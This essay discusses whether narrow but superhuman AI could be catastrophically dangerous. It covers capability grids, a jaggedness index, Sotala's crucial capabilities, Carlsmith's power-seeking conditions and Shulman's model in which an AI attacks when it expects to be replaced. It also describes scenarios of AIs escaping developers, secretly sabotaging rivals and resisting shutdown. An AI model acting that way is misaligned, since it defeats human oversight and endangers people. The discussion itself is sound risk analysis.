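# Narrow but superhuman AI: whether it can be dangerous without general reasoning, and whether it can train away its own weaknesses

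## What narrow, general and superhuman mean

Narrow but superhuman AI outperforms every person at some kind of task but lacks people's broad competence at other tasks. Chess programs are a familiar and harmless example. Researchers disagree about whether a system skilled at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or engineering a virus, could cause a catastrophe without being able to reason generally. They also disagree about whether such a system's weaknesses would last once it could find them and write its own training material to fix them.

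Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be very strong at some tasks and very weak at others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that its models had taken 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem had defeated mathematicians since the 1930s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, more cautiously credit AI with assisting "progress" on that problem. They also show a picture of coffee mugs and ask how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

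### Specialised systems and uneven general-purpose models

People use "narrow AI" to mean two quite different things. One is a specialised system, which engineers build and train for a single domain and which has no ability outside it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaZero, from the same laboratory, plays board games. Neither system can take the question about counting the mugs as input, so neither could miscount them.

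An uneven general-purpose model attempts almost any task, and is superhuman at some and poor at others. Many writers call such models "jagged". Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who wrote in 2024 that it is not always obvious which tasks a model will do well and which it will fail. A reasoning gap is a kind of problem that most people solve and a given AI system reliably fails. The term makes sense only for uneven general-purpose models.

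Evidence about narrow systems does not automatically apply to general ones. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, which shows that a system can teach itself a game whose rules determine the winner. This is weak evidence about whether a language model can improve its own legal arguments, because no fixed rules determine which argument is better. Inferring from general systems to narrow ones is just as unreliable. A language model that breaks into a network combines reading, programming and planning, so its success does not show what a specialised bug-finding program could do with nobody directing it.

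### The Levels of AGI grid

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. This definition combines two properties, performance and generality, which *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates separately. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The paper classifies systems in a grid, with a "narrow" column for those that handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and a "general" column for those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

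| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
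| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Level 0, below these, is for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. "Superhuman" is defined so strictly that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets only level 4.

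A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a model at the Competent level could be superhuman at some things without the label showing it. The full grid lists the same language models both as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow ones for short essays and simple programming. Morris and colleagues wrote that the order in which a system gains its skills matters for safety, and that gaining strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning might be dangerous.

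They also expected a narrow system to need more skill than a general one before people could rely on it in the same role. For an AI that takes on a substantive part of a job when a person calls on it, they thought a narrow system would likely need Expert performance, while a general one would need only Emerging performance. This is because a general model's abilities are uneven, so it may already perform much better at the particular job than its low overall rating suggests.

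The right-hand column is out of date. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a late-2026 model from Anthropic and, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called it "almost" AGI, on a definition limited to intellectual work at a computer. The grid is also weak because it has only two categories for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in several levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records their objection that the older scheme makes it binary. The objection is fair, because a model that handles nine-tenths of office work and a model that handles a third of it each have to go in one of two columns. Morris and colleagues themselves left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass.

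### Measuring unevenness

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why this unevenness is strange. One skill often predicts similar skills in people, but often not in language models. She cites a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Every model in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

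People are also better at some things than others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, conclude that unevenness is an "inherently anthropocentric concept". On their account, a model is jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently from those of the human population, so a model with the same distribution would count as smooth.

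Measuring the difference requires a list of abilities, which could be one of three kinds. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short and principled but may miss skills that humans lack. A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier to interpret, though one European catalogue contains about 14,000 of them. A list of the tasks people actually use the models for suits policymakers but changes with the economy.

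For each task *i* on the list, the model's score *x* becomes a distance from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

They then clip this number so that it cannot go above some limit *C* or below −*C*, for example 3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all *N* tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the mean of the clipped values. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything gets an index of 0.

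The worked example uses Google's Gemini models and two tests. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so *z* = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, so *z* = −1.02. The resulting index is 1.50. For the later Gemini 3 Pro it falls to 0.91, mostly because the puzzle score rose to 75%. Two tasks are too few to establish that models are becoming smoother, and the example is meant only to show the method. Because *z* is clipped at *C* = 3, a model slightly better than 99.9% of people and a model far beyond any person would count the same, so the index is least informative about the extreme skills that worry people most.

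The mug question comes from a set of 544 easy prompts, which Kelly and colleagues wrote in families of four close variants and ran on 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant, and rose to 100% when one success in several tries was enough. Most of these failures are therefore lapses on tasks the model can do, not reasoning gaps in the strict sense. The figures also don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the team kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had already failed it.

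Mollick's impression, by contrast, was that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model now lay in taste and judgment rather than simple errors. The model made a course website that was accurate but joyless, and a research paper that ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. The two findings are compatible, because if a model gets 97% of easy questions right and its errors fall at random, a person who asks ten of them will see no mistakes about three-quarters of the time.

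### Why abilities come out uneven

The leading explanation is that models become good where training data is plentiful and where something can check their answers. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that progress concentrates where data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. For example, a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) partly attributes this to internet photographs, in which clocks tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten. A model can memorise those pictures without learning how to read the hands.

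In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score comes from a verifier, which decides whether an answer is right. The verifier can be a program that runs the model's code, a proof checker, a vote among several answers, or another model. Some verifiers are much more trustworthy than others. In a vote, for example, most of the answers can share the same mistake.

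In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called training against automatically checkable rewards the major new stage in building language models. Models that practised on mathematics and code puzzles began to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how. Metz notes that the method suits mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and code can be tested, but works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences.

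This account predicts fairly well which skills will be strong, but it explains less well why a strong skill fails to carry over to related ones. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that enough training data can produce skill at a test without any general reasoning. Sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, is part of what separates general reasoning from skill at a test.

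Gaps in ability may also have causes other than scarce data. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment with an artificial task in which the researchers knew every intermediate step. The network had to add up numbers from a board of records, then combine one of the sums with information from earlier boards to predict the next one. A network could compute the sums correctly and still fail to use them in its prediction, or could lose them under further training. Whether large language models fail in the same way is an open question. The cause matters because the right data should close a gap caused by missing data, and a model able to write that data might close the gap unaided. More examples are less certain to help a network that already computes what it needs but does not use it.

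A curriculum is a selection and ordering of things to learn. In a self-generated curriculum, the system writes or selects its own training tasks and adjusts them to what it can and cannot yet do. Success on these tasks closes a gap elsewhere only if there is transfer, which is improvement on tasks that differ from the ones in training. For example, a model shows transfer if practising chess problems makes it better at planning a delivery route.

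Morris, Altman and colleagues expect AI abilities to remain uneven, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning to remove its relative weaknesses. They note that unusual strength in coding and AI research could be an early sign of systems improving themselves. The most extreme form of such self-improvement is a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware.

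### What counts as a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the highest bar with "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, thought this left out too much, because an AI might act too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

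He therefore added a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but can fall short of domination. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might gravely harm well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. He uses the term "crucial capability" for a single skill that could be enough to cause such harm, and names cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation as candidates. Even a historic disaster, such as an attack that shut down banks across a continent and killed a few thousand people, would not meet his definition of a catastrophe.

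## The view that one dangerous skill is enough

The idea of a crucial capability grew out of an older argument about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in almost every domain. The older argument has two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and a superintelligent AGI could take over the world. Sotala noticed that the second step depends on only some of the things a superintelligence could do. Set out in premises, his argument runs:

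1. A superintelligence would be dangerous because, by assumption, it would have every mental skill needed for a catastrophe.
2. Those skills are only some of its skills. It could cause the same catastrophe without being able to write a good poem or count coffee mugs.
3. An AI could have the dangerous skills without having the rest.
4. So an AI could be as dangerous as a superintelligence and still be worse than people at many things.

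He used this to answer the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which an AI could overtake people. An AI only has to be ahead on the dimensions that matter for harm.

Most of the dispute is about whether an AI can have the dangerous skills without general reasoning. This is easy to believe if the only skill needed is, for example, designing a virus, but harder if the AI must also choose a target, stay hidden, recover from mistakes and predict how governments will react. An AI with all those skills already has a large part of general reasoning. Sotala's full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, does not settle this. It mostly concerns AI advanced enough to count as general, but adds that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

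### The three example capabilities

In biological warfare, an AI would develop and release diseases. In cyberwarfare, it would attack the computers that run critical infrastructure. In social manipulation, it would persuade enough people to do what it wants, and a single head of state might be enough. Sotala adds that an AI could use one of these skills to get the benefit of another. A manipulative AI could recruit a biologist, and a hacking AI could steal secrets to use for blackmail.

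His evidence that such skills could do great harm comes mostly from what people have already done. The WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries in 2017 and disrupted health services. Malicious software disconnected three substations in Ukraine and cut power to about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. He concludes that causing a catastrophe probably doesn't require superhuman skill, and that the values of the people in a position to cause one have prevented it.

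These cases are better evidence that human-level ability is enough than that one skill is enough. The Soviet programme had factories and a state behind it, so it had plenty of general reasoning to draw on. WannaCry is closer to a single skill, because a worm spreads without anyone choosing each victim. But when Sotala wrote the chapter, he knew of no cyberattack that had directly killed anyone, and his threshold for a catastrophe is ten million deaths.

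How much skill an AI would need to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. Sotala gives biological warfare as an example. An AI that designs viruses would be more dangerous to a world that needs a year to produce a vaccine than to one that needs a week. A fixed score on a biology test therefore can't mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

One reader of the summary concluded that work on society's other weaknesses, such as its exposure to pandemics, also reduces the risk from AI. Another asked about safeguards that would fail against a superintelligence but work against a "dumb" AI. Sotala assumed that useful ones existed but found it hard to say what they were, because so much depends on how the technology and society turn out. But according to the chapter, some defences might be good enough to prevent world domination but not to prevent ten million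 deaths.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

An ability to cause harm is not yet a reason to expect it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, separates the ability from the properties that would make an AI use it against people. The AI systems that concern him meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering, or persuasion.
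- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A model can meet the advanced capability condition without being superior in every domain. An uneven general-purpose model could qualify and still misread clocks. But the condition is not very narrow, because "scientific research" covers far more than predicting protein shapes.

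Planning and strategic awareness can make a dangerous AI an opponent rather than just a cause of accidents. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that met all three conditions might work against the people trying to stop it, because power is useful for almost any objective. His full argument has six premises and ends with AI permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put the probability of that outcome at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% in 2022. In a footnote, he allows that the general worry about building agents more intelligent than humans may require AI to automate human thinking more fully than his capability condition implies.

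An AI system may be advanced in one dangerous skill and have few other abilities. It could still cause harm if a person supplied the planning and awareness, or if it acted on whatever partial judgement it has. Harm could also happen with nobody in charge, if institutions fail to prevent it.

### A person directs the system

In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses its skill in engineering and strategy to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In a modified version, the AI is superb at optimising production but cannot plan a campaign or understand its own situation. Some people who make this argument call such a system a "planning zombie", after the philosophers' zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences.

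A person who wanted power could still use a planning zombie. They would write the step-by-step plan, guide the system whenever it needed strategic judgement, hide what it was doing, and run it on a larger scale as the plan succeeded. Everyone else could end up as powerless as in the original story. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small historical example. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people supplied the intelligence, the target and the years of planning.

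Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* relies on the same division of work between a person and a model. It argues that an expert who wants to build a new bioweapon does not need AGI, only a model with powerful biological capabilities. It makes a similar argument about large cyberattacks and about non-experts building a dirty bomb. The article compares a narrow model to a toddler with a gun. The comparison shows that something unintelligent can kill, but a toddler can only shoot people nearby. The harm in the bioweapon example is on a much larger scale because an expert is involved.

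An obvious objection to the planning zombie is that the person and the AI together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions. General reasoning is still present, and has only moved from the machine to the person. Defenders of the argument answer that it matters where the reasoning is:

- Governments can use existing laws and access controls against people, whereas preventing an AI from developing dangerous aims of its own is an unsolved technical problem.
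- A person and an AI have to communicate, which leaves traces that investigators can look for.
- One person can direct only so many systems, whereas an autonomous AI has no such limit.

These differences are real, but they don't answer the objection, because none of them is a reason to think that a catastrophe can happen without general reasoning. If anything, they make a human-directed attack easier to stop than an autonomous one. The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that the general reasoning need not be in the AI. This matters for deciding which AI systems to restrict, because many people could supply the reasoning themselves.

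Another objection is that this is just the familiar problem of powerful technology in bad hands. Defenders reply that AI is different because it can be good at many things at once, anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing, and it keeps improving. The reply about copying is strong because copying a model's file, unlike building a nuclear weapon, requires no scarce material. The reply about breadth is hard to use in arguing that a narrow system is dangerous, because an AI that excels at research, manipulation, economic disruption and strategy is not narrow. Such an AI also has much of the strategic skill that a planning zombie is supposed to lack.

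Misuse probably needs its own solution, although another objection to this view is that solving the harder problem of controlling autonomous AI would also solve misuse. An AI with one dangerous skill may arrive years before one that can also plan, so a solution designed for the later system could come too late. Preventing misuse also depends on who has access to a model and how they use it, and an AI that reliably does what its user asks would also obey a malicious user.

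An AI with one superhuman skill could help a person cause destruction much more easily than it could help them rule. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that narrowly superhuman AI, specialised in biological or robotics engineering, could contribute to cheap superweapons such as swarms of autonomous drones or mirror life, which would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. It argues that only those who command a general superintelligence could dominate everyone else.

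### The system acts on its own with partial competence

If an AI has to wait until it is sure of winning before it turns on people, then only an extremely capable AI is a threat. Sotala uses a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman to show why an AI might not wait. Let *P* be the probability that an attack succeeds, and let *U* be how much the AI values each outcome. A rational AI attacks when:

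P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this rearranges to give the lowest chance of success at which attacking is worthwhile:

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)]

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose it expects its developers to replace it next month, so that cooperation is worth only 5. It will now attack if it thinks its chance is above 5%, even though it is no more skilled than before.

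Competition between AIs has the same effect. If a rival may take over first, each system gains less by waiting and has a reason to act when its chances are best, even if they are slim. Sotala describes a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many developers build systems that are not enormously capable and do not share human values. Many of these systems expect another to be stronger, so they turn on people despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also aim for something smaller than world takeover, such as more freedom to act or protection against a stronger AI.

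The chapter also lists reasons for an AI to hold back. It may care about people alive now, be unable to hide from retaliation, or depend on the human economy for electricity and repairs. A pandemic, unlike a gun, threatens everyone, so an AI with no other weapon might destroy the workforce that keeps it running. Such an attack would harm the AI less if it could rebuild infrastructure or if the economy were highly automated.

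A specialised system such as AlphaFold could not take this route, because it has no way to compare the value of cooperating with the value of attacking. The model applies to uneven general-purpose systems that have objectives and some understanding of their situation, and so meet Carlsmith's other two conditions at least in part. Sotala deliberately leaves out harm that an AI causes by accident while trying to cooperate, although accidents are the more likely danger from a system with no aims.

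If a system can weigh outcomes, gaps in its reasoning might make an attack either more likely or less likely. They could ruin a plan with many steps, since it can fail at any of them. They could also make the system overestimate its chances and attack when a better reasoner would have waited. Sotala lists irrationality as a factor that can make an attack more likely and also as one that can make it less likely.

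An AI that is unlikely to succeed at a takeover could still be dangerous, because the most destructive step may come before the attempt fails. However, AIs that attack at poor odds should also produce many failures that do little damage, and people could learn from those before a worse one. How much this helps depends on whether institutions pay attention to the early failures.

### Nobody is in charge and institutions respond badly

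Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that more people should ask whether a moderately intelligent AI could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that handles new threats badly. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Most published stories of AI takeover are instead about whether a very intelligent AI could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation.

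In Kendiukhov's main example, AIs slightly above human level in the relevant fields work with human sympathisers to develop a "supervirus". The research is slow, needs many experiments and partly takes place in public, on blogs and forums. The people who worry about it have no institutional power, and those who do are busy, think the concern is overblown, or are taking part. He also imagines a government ordering a developer to turn off its safety filters for the sake of competitiveness, companies rejecting a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%, and officials playing down early deaths.

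Because danger depends on defences, a given AI becomes more dangerous if the world's response gets worse, even if the AI gains no skill.

His evidence is a list of embarrassing incidents at AI companies. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark down. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her real email. The agent began deleting messages, and her attempts to stop it failed until she ran to her computer.

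These incidents show that experts make careless mistakes with AI. They are weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a virus project, because almost everyone would have a reason to act against a growing outbreak, while nobody outside the company has a reason to act over a deleted email. Kendiukhov also chose the incidents to illustrate his point, so they don't show how often companies catch such mistakes in time.

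The virus example involves AIs with bad goals and people who help them, so it is not a pure case of harm that nobody directs. Two older scenarios come closer. In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe as those measures replace what people want. Andrew Critch, another writer on AI risk, describes competing companies that automate until their systems form a web of production. Each system looks acceptable to deploy on its own, but regulation falls behind and the web as a whole gradually stops serving human survival. Neither scenario needs a single system that is good at everything, and of the arguments here, these two depend least on general reasoning. But they rely on many systems rather than one dangerous skill.

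Some readers of Kendiukhov's post doubted that low-competence failures could kill everyone. One commenter argued that without superintelligence or an AI that rapidly improves itself, a disaster that kills all humans is much less likely. AI development needs working chip factories, laboratories and networks, so a wide range of disasters would stop it and still leave survivors. The commenter imagined bots that can find a flaw in a million lines of code but can't invent new algorithms or keep their own code secure. In this scenario, the bots fill the internet with scams, viruses and buggy software until people go back to paper. Chip production then mostly stops, which stops AI progress.

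The commenter's doubt is convincing about extinction, because an AI with a few destructive skills is likely to damage the infrastructure it runs on before it can harm everyone. Sotala lists this dependence on infrastructure as a reason for an AI to hold back. The doubt is less convincing about catastrophe in Sotala's sense, because a collapse severe enough to end chip production could also interrupt food and medicine for far more than ten million people. Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. That would help with threats that build up slowly, but not if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself.

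### Which routes lead to permanent loss of control

All three routes could plausibly lead to ten million deaths, though nobody has shown that any of them would. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a general lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how current AI systems could become a catastrophic threat. The human-directed route requires the fewest assumptions, because people who can plan already exist and a few of them want mass casualties. An AI acting alone would also need objectives that conflict with people's and enough judgement to pursue them.

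Permanently taking control from humans is much harder than carrying out a mass-casualty attack. Such an attack may need to succeed only once, but to stay in control an AI would have to keep succeeding against people trying to remove it, handle whatever problems they create, and keep its own power supply and computers working. Transformer argues that narrow AI is dangerous but concedes that loss of control does depend on AGI.

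A person could use AI to take control from everyone else. Bales (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Defenders of the planning-zombie argument can therefore count a lasting dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if the ruler is human. But the dictator would need help with policing, production and politics for as long as the regime lasted, and a model that could only design viruses would not provide it.

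Sotala describes one case in which a crucial capability leads to world domination. In it, Google relies on an AI adviser for its strategy and grows too powerful for society to stop, while the adviser's code secretly sabotages rival AI projects. The crucial skill here is strategy, which includes much of the planning and awareness that a narrow system lacks, and the company supplies the rest. Similarly, in his scenario of gradual takeover, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to systems that start out narrow, but upgrades have made some of them general by the time they are making all the decisions.

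Critch's web of automated companies is the most plausible way for humans to lose control without any general AI, but it's unclear why the loss would be permanent. Narrow systems would not resist being switched off the way Carlsmith's power-seeking agents would, although the people who profit from them might.

One dangerous skill could also contribute to loss of control indirectly. Sotala thinks an AI is much more likely to gain a major strategic advantage than a decisive one, though he gives no figures. A disaster caused by one AI could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder. Even if people shut that AI down, a second, more capable one might then gain a decisive advantage.

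## The view that catastrophe takes general reasoning

An AI that tried to take power would face opponents who adapt. They would look for problems it cannot solve and keep confronting it with them, much as people have beaten a superhuman Go program by steering games into positions it misjudges. Being far ahead at one skill helps little, because opponents can avoid situations where that skill matters. No one can train the AI in advance on every response its opponents might invent.

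General reasoning lets people cope with situations they have never met, and a long struggle against humanity would consist mostly of such situations. This is the main argument that a system with basic gaps could not defeat or outlast human opposition. The argument is weaker for harm that is complete before anyone can react, or that spreads without further decisions, as a released pathogen does.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

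In *Keep the Future Human*, the physics professor Anthony Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and argues that the risks are most acute when a system is autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He wants people to build powerful AI tools but nothing that could replace humans altogether.

Aguirre defines a system as having strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. By these definitions, a self-driving car has autonomy and AlphaFold has intelligence, but neither has generality. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading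 model of 2023, has generality without the other two. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only humans combined all three.

He focuses on the combination because it makes people so effective and would let a digital system replace them outright. If a system lacks one of the properties, people still have a role. For example, someone has to decide which proteins AlphaFold should work on and what to do with the answers. Narrow systems also have a predictable scope. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess, so people know roughly where trouble could come from.

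A narrow task can still require broad understanding if mistakes have serious consequences. Aguirre gives the example of driving. A fairly small AI system can drive with reasonable reliability, but making it reliable enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the real world, because so many unusual things happen on the road. Taking over a country would presumably involve even more unusual events, and so would also require broad understanding.

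Aguirre does not think that AI is safe whenever one of the properties is missing. His comparison is between a chainsaw and a pet tiger: the chainsaw can kill, but it isn't inherently unsafe in the way the tiger is. He describes several dangers that would remain if nobody ever built full AGI:

- **Misuse:** Someone who wants new chemical weapons today has to find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. An obedient and highly capable AI would remove that obstacle for a great many people.
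- **Impersonation:** Machines that pass for people make scams, phishing and fake sexual images easier to produce, and can also disrupt public debate and elections.
- **Job losses:** Tools would replace fewer workers completely than AGI would, but he still expects huge displacement over a period of years.
- **Persuasion:** Companies could generate addictive content for one person at a time, and AI assistants could steer their users towards whatever the provider sells.

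He calls these dangers "probably, in principle" manageable, at least while the tools are about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. His claim is about whether institutions can cope, not how many people might die if they don't. Only the first danger on the list could obviously lead to ten million deaths.

Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. His account is therefore most useful for sorting weaker systems. AlphaFold is clearly on the safe side of his line, but a very capable general model that only answers questions may need just one piece of extra software to cross it.

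### Flaws that nobody has a reason to fix

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues more directly that early AGI could not conquer the world. Titotal first points out that all complex software has bugs and all people and animals have mental flaws. An AGI would be complex software that thinks, so titotal says we should expect it to have flaws too, unless someone gives a very good reason why not.

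Developers mainly remove flaws that hurt performance at the job they care about. Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories, and this didn't hurt his chess. Similarly, a company that builds an AI to run a paperclip factory will fix the AI's mistakes about paperclips but has no reason to fix its mistakes about geopolitics. The AI could try to correct itself, but only by using the same faulty reasoning. For example, a system that was virtually certain the Earth is flat would explain away each new piece of contrary evidence.

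Takeover also involves problems that nobody can solve by thinking alone. For example, titotal rejects the idea that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a few webcam frames of a falling apple. The footage contains no detectable trace of the fact that masses attract one another, so more intelligence would not help. Other problems need too much calculation. The Schrödinger equation governs how matter behaves at small scales, but solving it exactly for even a handful of atoms can require more units of computer memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment.

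An AI trying to invent a new weapon would have to run experiments, which take time, can fail through bad luck and give people a chance to notice them. It would also have to do things for which there is little training data, such as running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

On this account, an AI needs far more skill to succeed in an attack than to attempt one. Many systems would be able to escape their developers and attack, but would then fail. titotal calls these failures "warning shots". After each one, people would monitor AI more closely and spend more on safety, and might ban the kind of system responsible. If these defences improve faster than AI does, no system will ever be able to succeed.

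One objection is that a failed attack may not give people a useful warning if the AI attacked early because it expected a stronger rival soon, as in Sotala's wars of the desperate AIs. Such an AI might attack even if it rates its chances at 10%. If stronger and equally hostile AIs are about to arrive, as it expects, the warning comes too late to help much. If the stronger AIs turn out to be friendly, people would have been safe without the warning. This objection assumes that the AI is good at forecasting. A system with serious flaws may misjudge its rivals and attack years too early, which would give people time to learn from its failure.

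The more important limit is that titotal's examples of warning shots include a rogue AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it, which is already a catastrophe by Sotala's definition. The argument is therefore about extinction and permanent domination, and it does not rule out smaller disasters that most people would call catastrophic. It does not rule out misuse either, and titotal considers malicious humans a much greater threat than an AI with aims of its own.

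### Whether skills improve together

One reply to titotal is that companies will train AI in most of the skills a takeover needs, without intending a takeover. They want systems that can plan strategy, persuade people, secure computers, develop new technology and manage large organisations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of a country than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Fischer is therefore a poor comparison, because the flaws that would spoil a takeover are often ones a business would pay to remove.

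Skills also seem to improve together in general-purpose models. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, except tasks that both could do perfectly or that neither could do at all. A person, by contrast, usually gets better at one or a few things in a year.

Those who expect specialisation to persist compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to growing from ten years old to twenty. Children improve at everything, yet adults still specialise, and nobody is in the top 0.1% at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and management all at once. titotal similarly argues that the world's best triathlete would lose to a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. If AI works the same way, the best systems will be teams of specialised programs under a manager program, and people could replace a rebellious manager without losing much.

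The two sides are partly answering different questions, because an AI could surpass every human at every relevant skill and still be worse than the best specialised AI at each. Whether it could take over depends on who controls the specialised AIs. If people control them, the general AI has to beat people who have better tools than its own. Specialisation gives people no protection if the general AI can hire, steal or copy those tools. A team of specialised programs with an autonomous manager would also have all three of Aguirre's properties, even though no single part had all three.

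Even if every skill improves with each new model, one might stay far below the human average, and a plan that depends on that skill would still fail. So correlated progress is good evidence that future models will have fewer serious gaps, but weaker evidence that they will have none.

An AI that knew its own weaknesses could try to plan around them. titotal's critics say that a patient system would avoid any step it expected to fail, or manipulate someone into training it first. titotal replies that some steps will go wrong on the first try, just as a robot will get its first backflip wrong however many manuals it has read, and that a plan involving thousands of unpredictable people can't avoid all such steps.

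### A plan with 32 steps

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a single gap can matter. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, all of which have to work, and a system succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is:

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

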